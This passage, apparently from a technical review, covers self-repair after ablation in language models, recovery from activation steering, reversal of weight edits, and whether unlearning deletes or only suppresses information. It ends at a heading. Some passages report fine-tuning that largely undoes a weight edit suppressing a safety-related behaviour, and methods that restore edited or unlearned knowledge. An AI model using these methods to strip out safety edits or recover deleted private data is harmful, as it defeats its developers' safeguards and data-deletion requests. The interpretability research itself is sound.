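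A language model with frozen weights can't recover over days as the songbirds did. It can compensate only within a forward pass or through the text, with the same weights computing on different inputs. Unless the network trains further, ablating a head for one pass has the same effect on a given prompt as ablating it permanently, no matter how many times the prompt is run. Frozen models do, however, have a counterpart to the fast compensation that restored the mouse's plan.

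### Self-repair in language models

Researchers detect this compensation, which they call self-repair, by comparing two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the logit of the right answer, with every other component held at its normal output. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the component and everything downstream recomputes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

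self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been one earlier explanation for compensation because it rewards redundancy.

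Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers but rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a head that had supported the right answer sometimes raised that answer's probability.

Some of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and nothing else downstream changes, then

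change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. Experimenters can remove this part of the compensation by keeping the scaling factor at its original value.

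Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the ablated one's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons, responding to that head, subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. These neurons differ between prompts.

The best-studied case is the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about John's gift with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The direct contribution of eight previously identified backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight heads at their original outputs, the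 preference fell by a further 0.57, so the extra contribution did support the answer.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in this circuit to two heads that are not backup heads. These two normally lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat, and they have less to suppress once the copying heads are removed.

### Backup or released opposition

It is tempting to think of a backup head as a spare part that starts working when the main part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it responds to the main part all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied the strength of that signal, λ, instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their normal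 values, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each downstream component contributed to the original answer, and fitted the line

E(λ) = b + γλ

where b is the component's baseline and γ its sensitivity to the signal.

In an invented example, b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, so the component contributes −1 in normal operation and 0.5 once the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation would show a rise of 1.5, which looks like a backup starting up, even though the component has followed the same rule throughout. Under that rule, a half-strength signal would give a contribution of −0.25. A true backup would stay at its resting level until the signal became too weak, then begin to contribute.

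Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those contributed more as it weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch, though other smooth curves might fit as well. The experiments on the four models cover only one task and one token position. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

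The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to. With b = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in normal operation and 1 when the signal is gone. It looks dormant in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues would expect, and it also fits Ahmad and colleagues' line.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair into released suppression, extra contributions from all other components, and rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, these other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as released suppression. The known suppressing heads therefore explain only part of the repair. But this measurement doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't establish whether the other components respond linearly or only past a threshold. Repair also occurred when the researchers stored certain heads'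 weights at lower precision instead of ablating the heads, so it isn't limited to ablation.

### Small effects and paired ablations

A small ablation effect can mean that a component does little, or that it does a lot and the rest of the network compensates when it is removed. For example, removing the three copying heads in GPT-2 small reduces the preference for "Mary" by only 11% because the rest of the network compensates. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by holding the downstream components at their normal outputs, which reveals the direct effect, or by ablating the suspected backup as well.

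Suppose heads A and B can each supply the full answer, while head C has nothing to do with the task:

| Ablated | Loss in logits |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 0 |

The three heads look equally useless when ablated one at a time. The interaction between two heads is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is 4 for A and B, and 0 for A and C. A negative interaction suggests that the heads depend on each other. If A passes information to B and the answer depends on both, removing either or both causes a loss of 4, so the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

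Researchers have long used the same reasoning with animals. Two areas of the monkey brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that permanently removing either one impairs these movements only temporarily, while removing both impairs them persistently. In the GPT-2 circuit, ablating the copying heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects combined.

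The compute needed to test all pairs grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a backup may matter only when three heads are missing at once. Gong and colleagues start from a known set of important heads. They measure each remaining head's ablation effect with that set present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They also prove that the second measurement can be necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based on those can separate them.

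In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model did so 67% of the time, and chance is 50%. The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. This control matters because heavy damage can make many unrelated heads look more important.

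Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the important heads to be known already, and they are harder to find if self-repair hides them.

Single ablations are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they often rank highest even when an ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Mistakes are more likely for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

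### Recovery while steering is still on

A model can also counteract an intervention through the text it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics, so the steering was still working.

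Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved this way less than 1% of the time. In 7,892 answers without steering, none of the models started again. The difference between models may come from size, architecture or training. The counts include only announced corrections, so they miss any answer that returned to the subject without comment.

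The researchers then gave the off-topic text to Llama-3.3-70B without steering, so the model recomputed the cache and only the words carried over. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections were improvements, compared with about half of the steered model's. The written words are therefore enough to prompt a correction, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering.

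Staying on the subject afterwards is harder to explain, because the vector continues to push at every token. The researchers compared three ways of continuing 447 corrected answers, all under steering, and had a judge rate how relevant each continuation was:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
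| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement over starting with nothing. The rest may come from the correction's wording, which could be a stronger cue than a neutral explanation, or from internal changes that accompany the correction.

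## Undoing changes to the weights

Anyone who kept the old weights can reverse a weight edit exactly by loading them again. Someone who downloads an edited model usually has only the new weights. Many different originals could have led to those weights, so that person can't calculate the original ones without further information. They may still be able to restore the old behaviour if the edited weights preserve enough of what produced it.

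Engineers can also design edits to be reversible. The method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) keeps each edit in a separate module with its own key. Deleting a key restored the original prediction for the edited fact and left the other edits working.

### A rank-one edit

The simplest kind of edit adds the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ to a matrix:

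W′ = W + uvᵀ

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix uvᵀ to the weights, which means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of v. The edit changes the output for an input q by u(vᵀq). Subtracting uvᵀ undoes it, so only u and v need to be stored. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, that means storing 20,000 numbers instead of 64 million.

Suppose a matrix converts the vector for "Colosseum", k = (1, 2), into a score for "Rome" and a score for "Paris". With a semicolon between the rows, let

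W = [4 0; 0 1]

The scores are Wk = (4, 2), so the answer is "Rome". An editor now adds uvᵀ with u = (0, 5) and v = (0, 1):

W′ = [4 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 0 5] = [4 0; 0 6]

The scores become (4, 12), and the answer changes to "Paris".

Someone who has only W′ can split it into rank-one pieces with a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of pieces σabᵀ. The vectors a and b have length 1, and the vectors of different pieces are perpendicular. The singular value σ is the size of the piece. Here the pieces are [0 0; 0 6], with size 6, and [4 0; 0 0], with size 4. Removing the larger one leaves scores of (4, 0), so "Rome" returns. The matrix is still not W, because removing that piece removed the original 1 as well as the edit.

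This works only if the edit is large. With u = (0, 2), the edited matrix is [4 0; 0 3] and the scores are (4, 6), so the answer is again "Paris". But the largest piece now belongs to the original matrix, so removing it keeps the edit and reduces the score for "Rome" to 0, giving (0, 6).

### Old answers from edited weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this approach on 310 facts that they had edited with ROME, one at a time. They removed the largest pieces of the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next token matched that of the original model. These are the results for the number of pieces that worked best in each model:

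| Model | Pieces removed | Old answer returns | Edited answer remains | KL divergence from the original model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 → 1.62 |

In GPT2-XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98), and removing it alone restored 87% of the answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and removing only the largest restored 5%.

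The method removes edits more reliably than it restores the original answers. For about 18% of the facts in GPT-J, the repaired model gave neither the edited answer nor the original one. In GPT2-XL, the original model placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, the edited model placed it in Venezuela, and the repaired model placed it in Mexico. Most other failures are differences in wording, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player".

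Youssef and colleagues knew the original answers when they compared different numbers of pieces, but a user with only the edited model would not know them. The best number depends heavily on the editing method. It was one for MEND, but for AlphaEdit it was 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, and even then only 64% of the old answers returned in Llama. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, which makes the edit less prominent, as in the example with u = (0, 2). MEMIT edits were also harder to reverse, especially when the researchers had made 1,000 at once.

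Removing the largest pieces also undoes edits that the user may want to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead shrink only some entries within those pieces, chosen to affect particular facts. In a test with ROME on GPT2-XL, 74% of the other edits kept their edited answers, compared with 21% when they removed the pieces entirely. They expect this to work only for a moderate number of edits, because the traces of too many edits would overlap.

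The old answer can return without any change to the edited weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that is placed before the prompt. They tested it on 1,000 other facts, in three models and with five editing methods, and it restored the model's original top answer for 80% of them. In the same comparison, the method from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which instead switches off selected entries of the edited matrices, restored about 73%, and a prefix made of ordinary text restored 49%.

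The prefix can't contain the answers to facts it was not trained on, so the edited model must still hold most of them. However, Baser and colleagues used the original model to train the prefix, so someone with only the edited weights could not have produced it the same way. The approach also improved recall of facts in unedited models, so part of its success may come from making facts easier to retrieve in general rather than from counteracting the edit.

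### When fine-tuning restores the behaviour but not the weights

Further training can reverse an edit's effect without anyone intending it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed a safety-related behaviour, and the other made answers shorter. For the shorter answers, the edit was

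W′ = W + a d(dᵀW)

where d is the steering direction, with length 1, and a sets the strength. This is a rank-one edit with u = ad and v = Wᵀd. It amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along d, so it needs no hook during the forward pass.

The researchers then trained the edited models further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. Neither was an attempt to undo the edits. These are the averages over the five models:

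| | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that produce the safety-related behaviour | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

The share of an edit's effect that fine-tuning removes is

loss = (tuned − edited) / (original − edited)

For the safety-related behaviour, this share averaged 69% after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. (The 69% is the mean of the five models' separate results, so it differs slightly from the figure calculated from the table's averages.) The edit for shorter answers lost 27% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and none of it after reinforcement learning.

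To find out whether training had reversed the edit itself, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each matrix writes along d, which is the length of dᵀW:

restored = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

If this length was 10 originally, 15 after the edit and 14.98 after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has undone 0.02/5 = 0.4% of the change. The average over all 20 runs was also 0.4%. In the five runs that lost 69% of the effect on the safety-related behaviour, the average was only 1%. A vector can change direction without changing length, so the researchers also compared the whole fine-tuning update with the original edit. By that measure, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run.

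This is the clearest case of behaviour recovering without the state being reversed. The edit was still in the weights, but most of its effect on the safety-related behaviour was gone. Training must have restored the behaviour by changing something else, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. It could be an existing pathway that the edit had not changed or a newly learned one.

The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so we can't conclude from the figures of 69% and 2% that reinforcement learning preserves edits better. About 0.1% of the supervised examples demonstrated the behaviour that the edit had suppressed, whereas the reinforcement learning only gave low scores to some answers that lacked it. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the edit's effect, while SOLAR-10.7B kept none. The same training also made the behaviour more common in an unedited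 SOLAR, so part of the behaviour's recovery in the edited model may not be a response to the edit.

Factual edits can fail in the same way. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. In another combination, the success rate rose from 78% to 81%, so some failed edits began to work after training on unrelated data. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers made more edits fail than fine-tuning the whole network did, even though it left the edited matrices unchanged.

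### Unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The usual standard is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Unlearning is therefore an attempt to undo part of the training without a copy of the retrained model's weights.

The trained weights may not contain enough information to remove the effect of particular training examples, even together with a list of what to delete. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can lead to the same model and yet require different models after the same deletion. Suppose a program classifies numbers as large if they are at least as big as the smallest "large" example in its training data. The examples 3 and 5 give a threshold of 3, and so do 3 and 9. After deleting the 3, the threshold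 should be 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the old threshold and the deleted example are both 3 in each case, so they aren't enough to determine the new threshold.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies the results of unlearning by whether brief retraining, called "relearning", restores the lost knowledge and whether the model's other knowledge collapsed too. The retraining uses no more data than the model was supposed to forget. The ideal result is an irreversible loss of the chosen data without damage to the model's other knowledge.

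Accuracy after unlearning is a poor guide to whether relearning can restore what was lost. Xu and colleagues made 100 successive deletions in a 6-billion-parameter model by training it on random labels. Accuracy on the data to be forgotten fell from 79% to 0.1% with small training steps and to 0.0% with large ones. Relearning brought it back to 81% in the model trained with small steps, but only to 4% in the model trained with large steps.

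They therefore also measured changes in the activations. One of their measures, the mean PCA distance, takes the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most at each layer. It records where the average activation lies in the plane of those two directions, before and after unlearning:

distance = √[(p₁′ − p₁)² + (p₂′ − p₂)²]

The result is the average distance over all layers. If a layer's average activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the distance is 5. If relearning brings it back to (2.6, 1.8), the distance falls to 1. The measure doesn't detect changes perpendicular to the plane or changes that cancel in the average.

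For gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted data worse, the results after 100 deletions were:

| Learning rate (step size) | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 9.6 | 81% | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9% | 11.5 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 133 | 2% | 105 |

All three models looked badly damaged after unlearning, but the distance distinguished the one that would not recover from the other two. The table covers only three step sizes, too few to determine the distance at which recovery becomes impossible.

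Xu and colleagues found one case where a loss seemed irreversible even though the model did not collapse generally. A method that changes only selected weights reduced accuracy on the forgotten data from 79% to 28%, and relearning raised it only to 32%, but this relearning used unrelated texts. In their main experiments, relearning on just a tenth of the forgotten data restored performance. The damage was also not small, since accuracy on the data to be kept fell by 14 points.

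Unlearning can also be undone by accident. In *CATA* (2026), image classifiers that unlearned several classes in sequence partly regained the earlier classes as they unlearned later ones.

### Suppression and deletion

A model that fails to produce some information may still encode it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call information deleted if it is gone from every layer, and suppressed if the middle layers still encode it but it no longer reaches the output.

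A classifier's outputs can't show whether a class has been suppressed or deleted. Suppose the classifier computes a feature f, which is 1 for pictures of birds and 0 for all others, and its score for "bird" is wf, with w = 1. Setting w to 0 suppresses the class, while changing the earlier layers so that f is always 0 deletes it. Both changes make the score 0 for every possible picture.

Further training can distinguish the two classifiers. Suppose the experimenter trains w for one step on a picture of a bird, with a target score of 1, a step size of 0.5 and an error of ½(1 − wf)², where wf is the score. The step changes w by 0.5 × f(1 − wf). In the suppressed classifier, f is 1 and w starts at 0, so w and the score both rise to 0.5. In the other classifier, f is 0, so w doesn't change and the score stays at 0.

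In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a general version of this. If two models give the same outputs but use different features, a single training step on the output weights can make their outputs differ. They also show that retraining after deleting even a tiny share of the data can produce a feature that the original model never had. In that case, erasing features from the original model is not enough to match the retrained one.

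*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) demonstrates the problem in trained models. The experimenters took a model that had been trained on the unwanted data and taught it to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen that data. When they then trained both models on the data, the imitator learned it much faster. A model with random starting weights, taught to imitate the same outputs, had no such advantage. The first imitator's advantage therefore came from its earlier training, which its outputs no longer showed.

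Jang and colleagues looked for suppressed information directly, in image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes by one of 12 methods. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to that class, then pushed these features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model:

new value = unlearned + 10 × (original − unlearned)

The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods, with the push applied at layer 10.

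| Method | Birds, before → after | Gas pumps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class, from a pretrained model | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% |
| Random labels | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1% → 48% | 0% → 39% |
| Bad-T, which imitates a badly trained model | 10% → 0% | 0% → 1% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With eight of the 12 methods, accuracy rose above 80% for both classes. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information.

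The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the test supplies the information it is meant to detect. If a feature has a value of 4 in the original model and the unlearned model has kept it intact, the formula gives 4 and changes nothing. If unlearning has reduced the feature to 0, the formula gives 40, so the push is strongest where the feature has disappeared. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn the features into the right label, but not that the unlearned model still computes those features.

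The retrained classifier never saw the class during fine-tuning, yet the push restored the class almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on a much larger set of images, whose effects retraining did not remove. That is plausible, but a push ten times the natural difference might also produce the label in a model that had never encountered the class.

Relearning tests have a similar problem, since enough examples can teach any model the missing information. Some of the models that Xu and colleagues retrained reached 84% on the forgotten data, above the original 79%, so relearning had taught them something new. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) therefore train the output layer on artificial activations instead of real examples. They compare the recovery with that of a model retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods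 allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the retrained model did.

Output tests can still expose suppression if at least one prompt elicits the information. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions that models answered wrongly after unlearning. On one set of science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for a retrained model. This is good evidence of suppression, because reordering the options gave the models no new information. On a second set of questions, the figures were 9% and 7%. That is no clear difference, but it doesn't prove the information was deleted.

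### When reversibility is a defect

Experimenters want to reverse an ablation so that they can compare the same network with and without a component, but someone who asks a company to delete private data wants the deletion to be permanent. Storing edits in removable modules leaves the old answers in the model, so the edits are easy to undo, but this method would be a bad way to delete a home address.

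Whether other weight edits should be reversible depends on the edit. Youssef and colleagues' method can remove planted misinformation, but it can also remove a justified correction. A high reversibility score therefore counts in favour of an intervention only if someone should be able to undo it.

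## A small network computed by hand

Specificity, timing and reversibility already conflict in an invented network with only two units and one output. At each step t, the units take the values

a(t) = 0.5a(t−1) + 0.5 + e(t−1)

b(t) = 0.5b(t−1) + 0.5

The network then emits e(t) = 1 if a(t) is at least 1.5, and e(t) = 0 otherwise. e(t) feeds back into a at the next step, much as the tokens a language model has just written become part of its input. Unit b does not affect anything else.

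The network rests at a = b = 1 and e = 0, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. The experimenter wants to change a, so any change in b is a side effect. All interventions happen at step 1, just before the network emits.

### Four interventions of unequal size

Ablation sets a to 0. Both patches copy values from another run, in which (a, b) was (1.4, 0.8). The unit patch copies only a, and the whole-state patch copies both units. Weak steering adds the vector (0.4, 0.16).

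| Intervention | (a, b) at step 1 | a at steps 2, 3, 4, 5 | Side effect ÷ target effect | Deviation in a is 0.1 or less from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 | 0 | Step 5 |
| Unit patch | (1.4, 1) | 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 1.03 | 0 | Step 3 |
| Whole-state patch | (1.4, 0.8) | 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 1.03 | 0.5 | Step 3 |
| Weak steering | (1.4, 1.16) | 1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 1.03 | 0.4 | Step 3 |

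None of these raises *a* to 1.5, so the network keeps outputting 0 and every deviation halves at each step. A deviation of *d* at step 1 is *d* × 0.5^(*t*−1) at step *t*.

Ablation is more specific than steering, with a ratio of 0 against 0.4, but takes two steps longer to wear off. It takes longer only because it moves a by 1, while steering moves a by 0.4. If the experimenter weakens the ablation by setting a to 0.6, the deviation is also 0.4 and falls to 0.1 at step 3. The weaker ablation still has no side effect, so steering no longer has any advantage. Experimenters therefore need to match the strength of two interventions before comparing their recovery.

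The recovery time also depends on how recovery is defined. If an intervention counts as undone once 90% of its own initial effect has gone, the network recovers from all four at step 5, whatever their size.

Ahmad and colleagues put ablations and patches on a common scale of strength. If a component has the value v₁ in the normal run and v₂ in a contrasting run, setting it to v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (v₂ − v₁)

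where m is the average of v₁ and v₂. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1.4, leaving a alone is a dose of 1 and the patch is a dose of −1. The full ablation is a dose of 6, and the scaled-down one a dose of 3. On this view zero, mean and resample ablation are all doses on the same axis, but the data determine how large they are and the experimenter usually doesn't check. Ahmad and colleagues vouch for their straight-line rule for compensation only between −1 and 1. Even the scaled-down ablation lies outside that range, although it moves a exactly as far as the patch does, because it moves a the other way.

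### A push that becomes permanent

Strong steering adds (1, 0.4), the weak vector multiplied by 2.5. This makes a equal to 2 at step 1, so the network emits 1, and that output increases a again at the next step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.875 | 3 |
| b | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network has a second resting state at a = 3, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. A push of 0.49 to a would fade completely, but a push of 0.5 has a permanent effect. So whether steering is reversible here depends on its strength, and a 2% difference can decide it. Repeating a weak push can have the same effect as a stronger one. If the experimenter adds the weak vector at steps 1 and 2, a reaches 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 at the second step and the network switches on.

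Something similar may happen inside language models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers pull disturbed activations back into them. According to the paper, steering works when it pushes the activations into another basin. The correction by later layers happens within one forward pass, whereas the small network needs several steps and its own output.

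The specificity score of strong steering changes with time, even though the intervention ends after step 1. The side effect is 0.4 of the target effect at step 1, 0.13 at step 2 and 0.06 at step 3, and the ratio keeps falling towards 0. An experimenter who took the first measurement at step 10 would conclude that the steering had changed only a.

Steering at every step would be worse in this network. With (1, 0.4) added each time, a settles at 5 and b at 1.8, and the output is still a steady stream of 1s. A single push produces the same output and lets b return to normal. Zhu and Zhu found that short bursts of steering often had a similar advantage over steering every token. They also tested schedules that faded the strength gradually or adapted it to the model's activations. These gave more control in several settings, but didn't consistently beat the short burst on control and accuracy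 together.

### Taking the push back

Suppose the experimenter wants to undo the strong steering. By step 2, half of the added vector is left, which is (0.5, 0.2). The emitted 1 has added another 1 to a. These are the possible repairs:

| Repair | a at step 2 | b at step 2 | a settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Subtract (0.5, 0.2) at step 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Erase the emitted 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
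| Subtract (0.5, 0.2) and erase the emitted 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract (1, 0.4) at step 1, before the network emits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting what is left of the vector restores b but not a. The emitted 1 still holds a above the threshold, so the network emits another 1 and a rises back to 3. The output preserves the effect of the push. Erasing the 1 without subtracting the vector also narrowly fails, because a lands exactly on the threshold of 1.5. If the push had been 0.9 instead of 1, erasing the 1 would have left a at 1.45, and the remaining effect would have faded without further intervention.

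Subtraction at step 1 needs no other repair because the network has not produced any output yet. Shih and colleagues' experiment is an example, since they subtracted a steering vector at a later layer before the model had produced a word.

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) measured how deleting generated text affects steering. Their method checks an answer for signs of untruth after each token. If it finds them, it deletes the last ten tokens and has the model rewrite them with steering on. They scored Llama 2 7B by the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The unsteered model scored 66.5%. Steering without deletion lowered the score to 62.1%, while steering with deletion raised it to 80.6%. Deletion also makes steering begin ten tokens earlier, so the difference between the two steered scores isn't due only to removing the bad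 text.

### Two kinds of memory

The role of text as memory is the subject of Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*. They compare a language model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can add one word before each loss. If S(k) is the text so far and M(S(k)) the next token, the whole process is

S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k))

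The model needs to carry only the text from one step to the next. It caches keys and values to save time, but it could recompute exactly the same ones from the text.

That last point no longer holds after steering, because the cache then contains values that the text alone would not produce. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the two kinds of memory. They built a steering vector from passages that describe pleasant and unpleasant states. They had a model write six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and steered it only while it wrote about one of them. They then turned steering off and asked the model to choose a place.

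Steering towards pleasant states made the model more likely to choose the steered place. Part of this effect remained when the model recomputed its cache from the text without steering, so the text alone was enough to influence the choice. The effect was larger when the model kept its original cache. In a second version, the model wrote everything without steering, and the experimenters steered only while it read the finished text back in. The text was therefore identical in every condition, but the choice still shifted with the strength and sign of the steering. Both the text and the cache influenced the choice in five of the seven models. Steering with random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

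In the small network, the only hidden memory of the push is what remains of it in a and b, and this halves at every step. A cached value doesn't fade this way, so in a language model the experimenter may have to repair the cache even long after the push.

### Easier to switch on than off

A push of 0.5 is enough to switch the network on. Switching it off from a = 3 takes a push of more than 1.5 in the opposite direction. Subtracting the strong steering vector at that point therefore has no lasting effect, because a falls only to 2 and then climbs back.

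Methods that replace the value of *a* do better. Setting *a* to 0, 0.6 or 1.4 for one step makes the network output a 0, and then *a* returns to 1 and stays there. The ablation that wore off within a few steps at rest is therefore permanent when the network is on, so reversibility depends on both the intervention and the network's state.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Akarlar ran each of 61 prompts 20 times and found 27 that produced both correct and false answers. Akarlar then patched activations between correct and false runs of the same prompt, soon after the runs diverged. At the best layer for each direction, a single patch turned 87.5% of correct runs false but only 33.3% of false runs correct.

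This is suggestive at most. Each figure comes from 24 trials. The prompts gave a correct answer in only 10.4% of unpatched reruns, so the model may usually give false answers when anything disturbs it. The study used control patches only to test repairs, and it doesn't report how many correct runs an unrelated patch would have spoiled.

In the small network, one patch always switches the output off, because *a* reads only the latest emission. A language model can still read its earlier wrong words after a patch, which may be one reason single patches rarely repaired an answer.

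### What two units leave out

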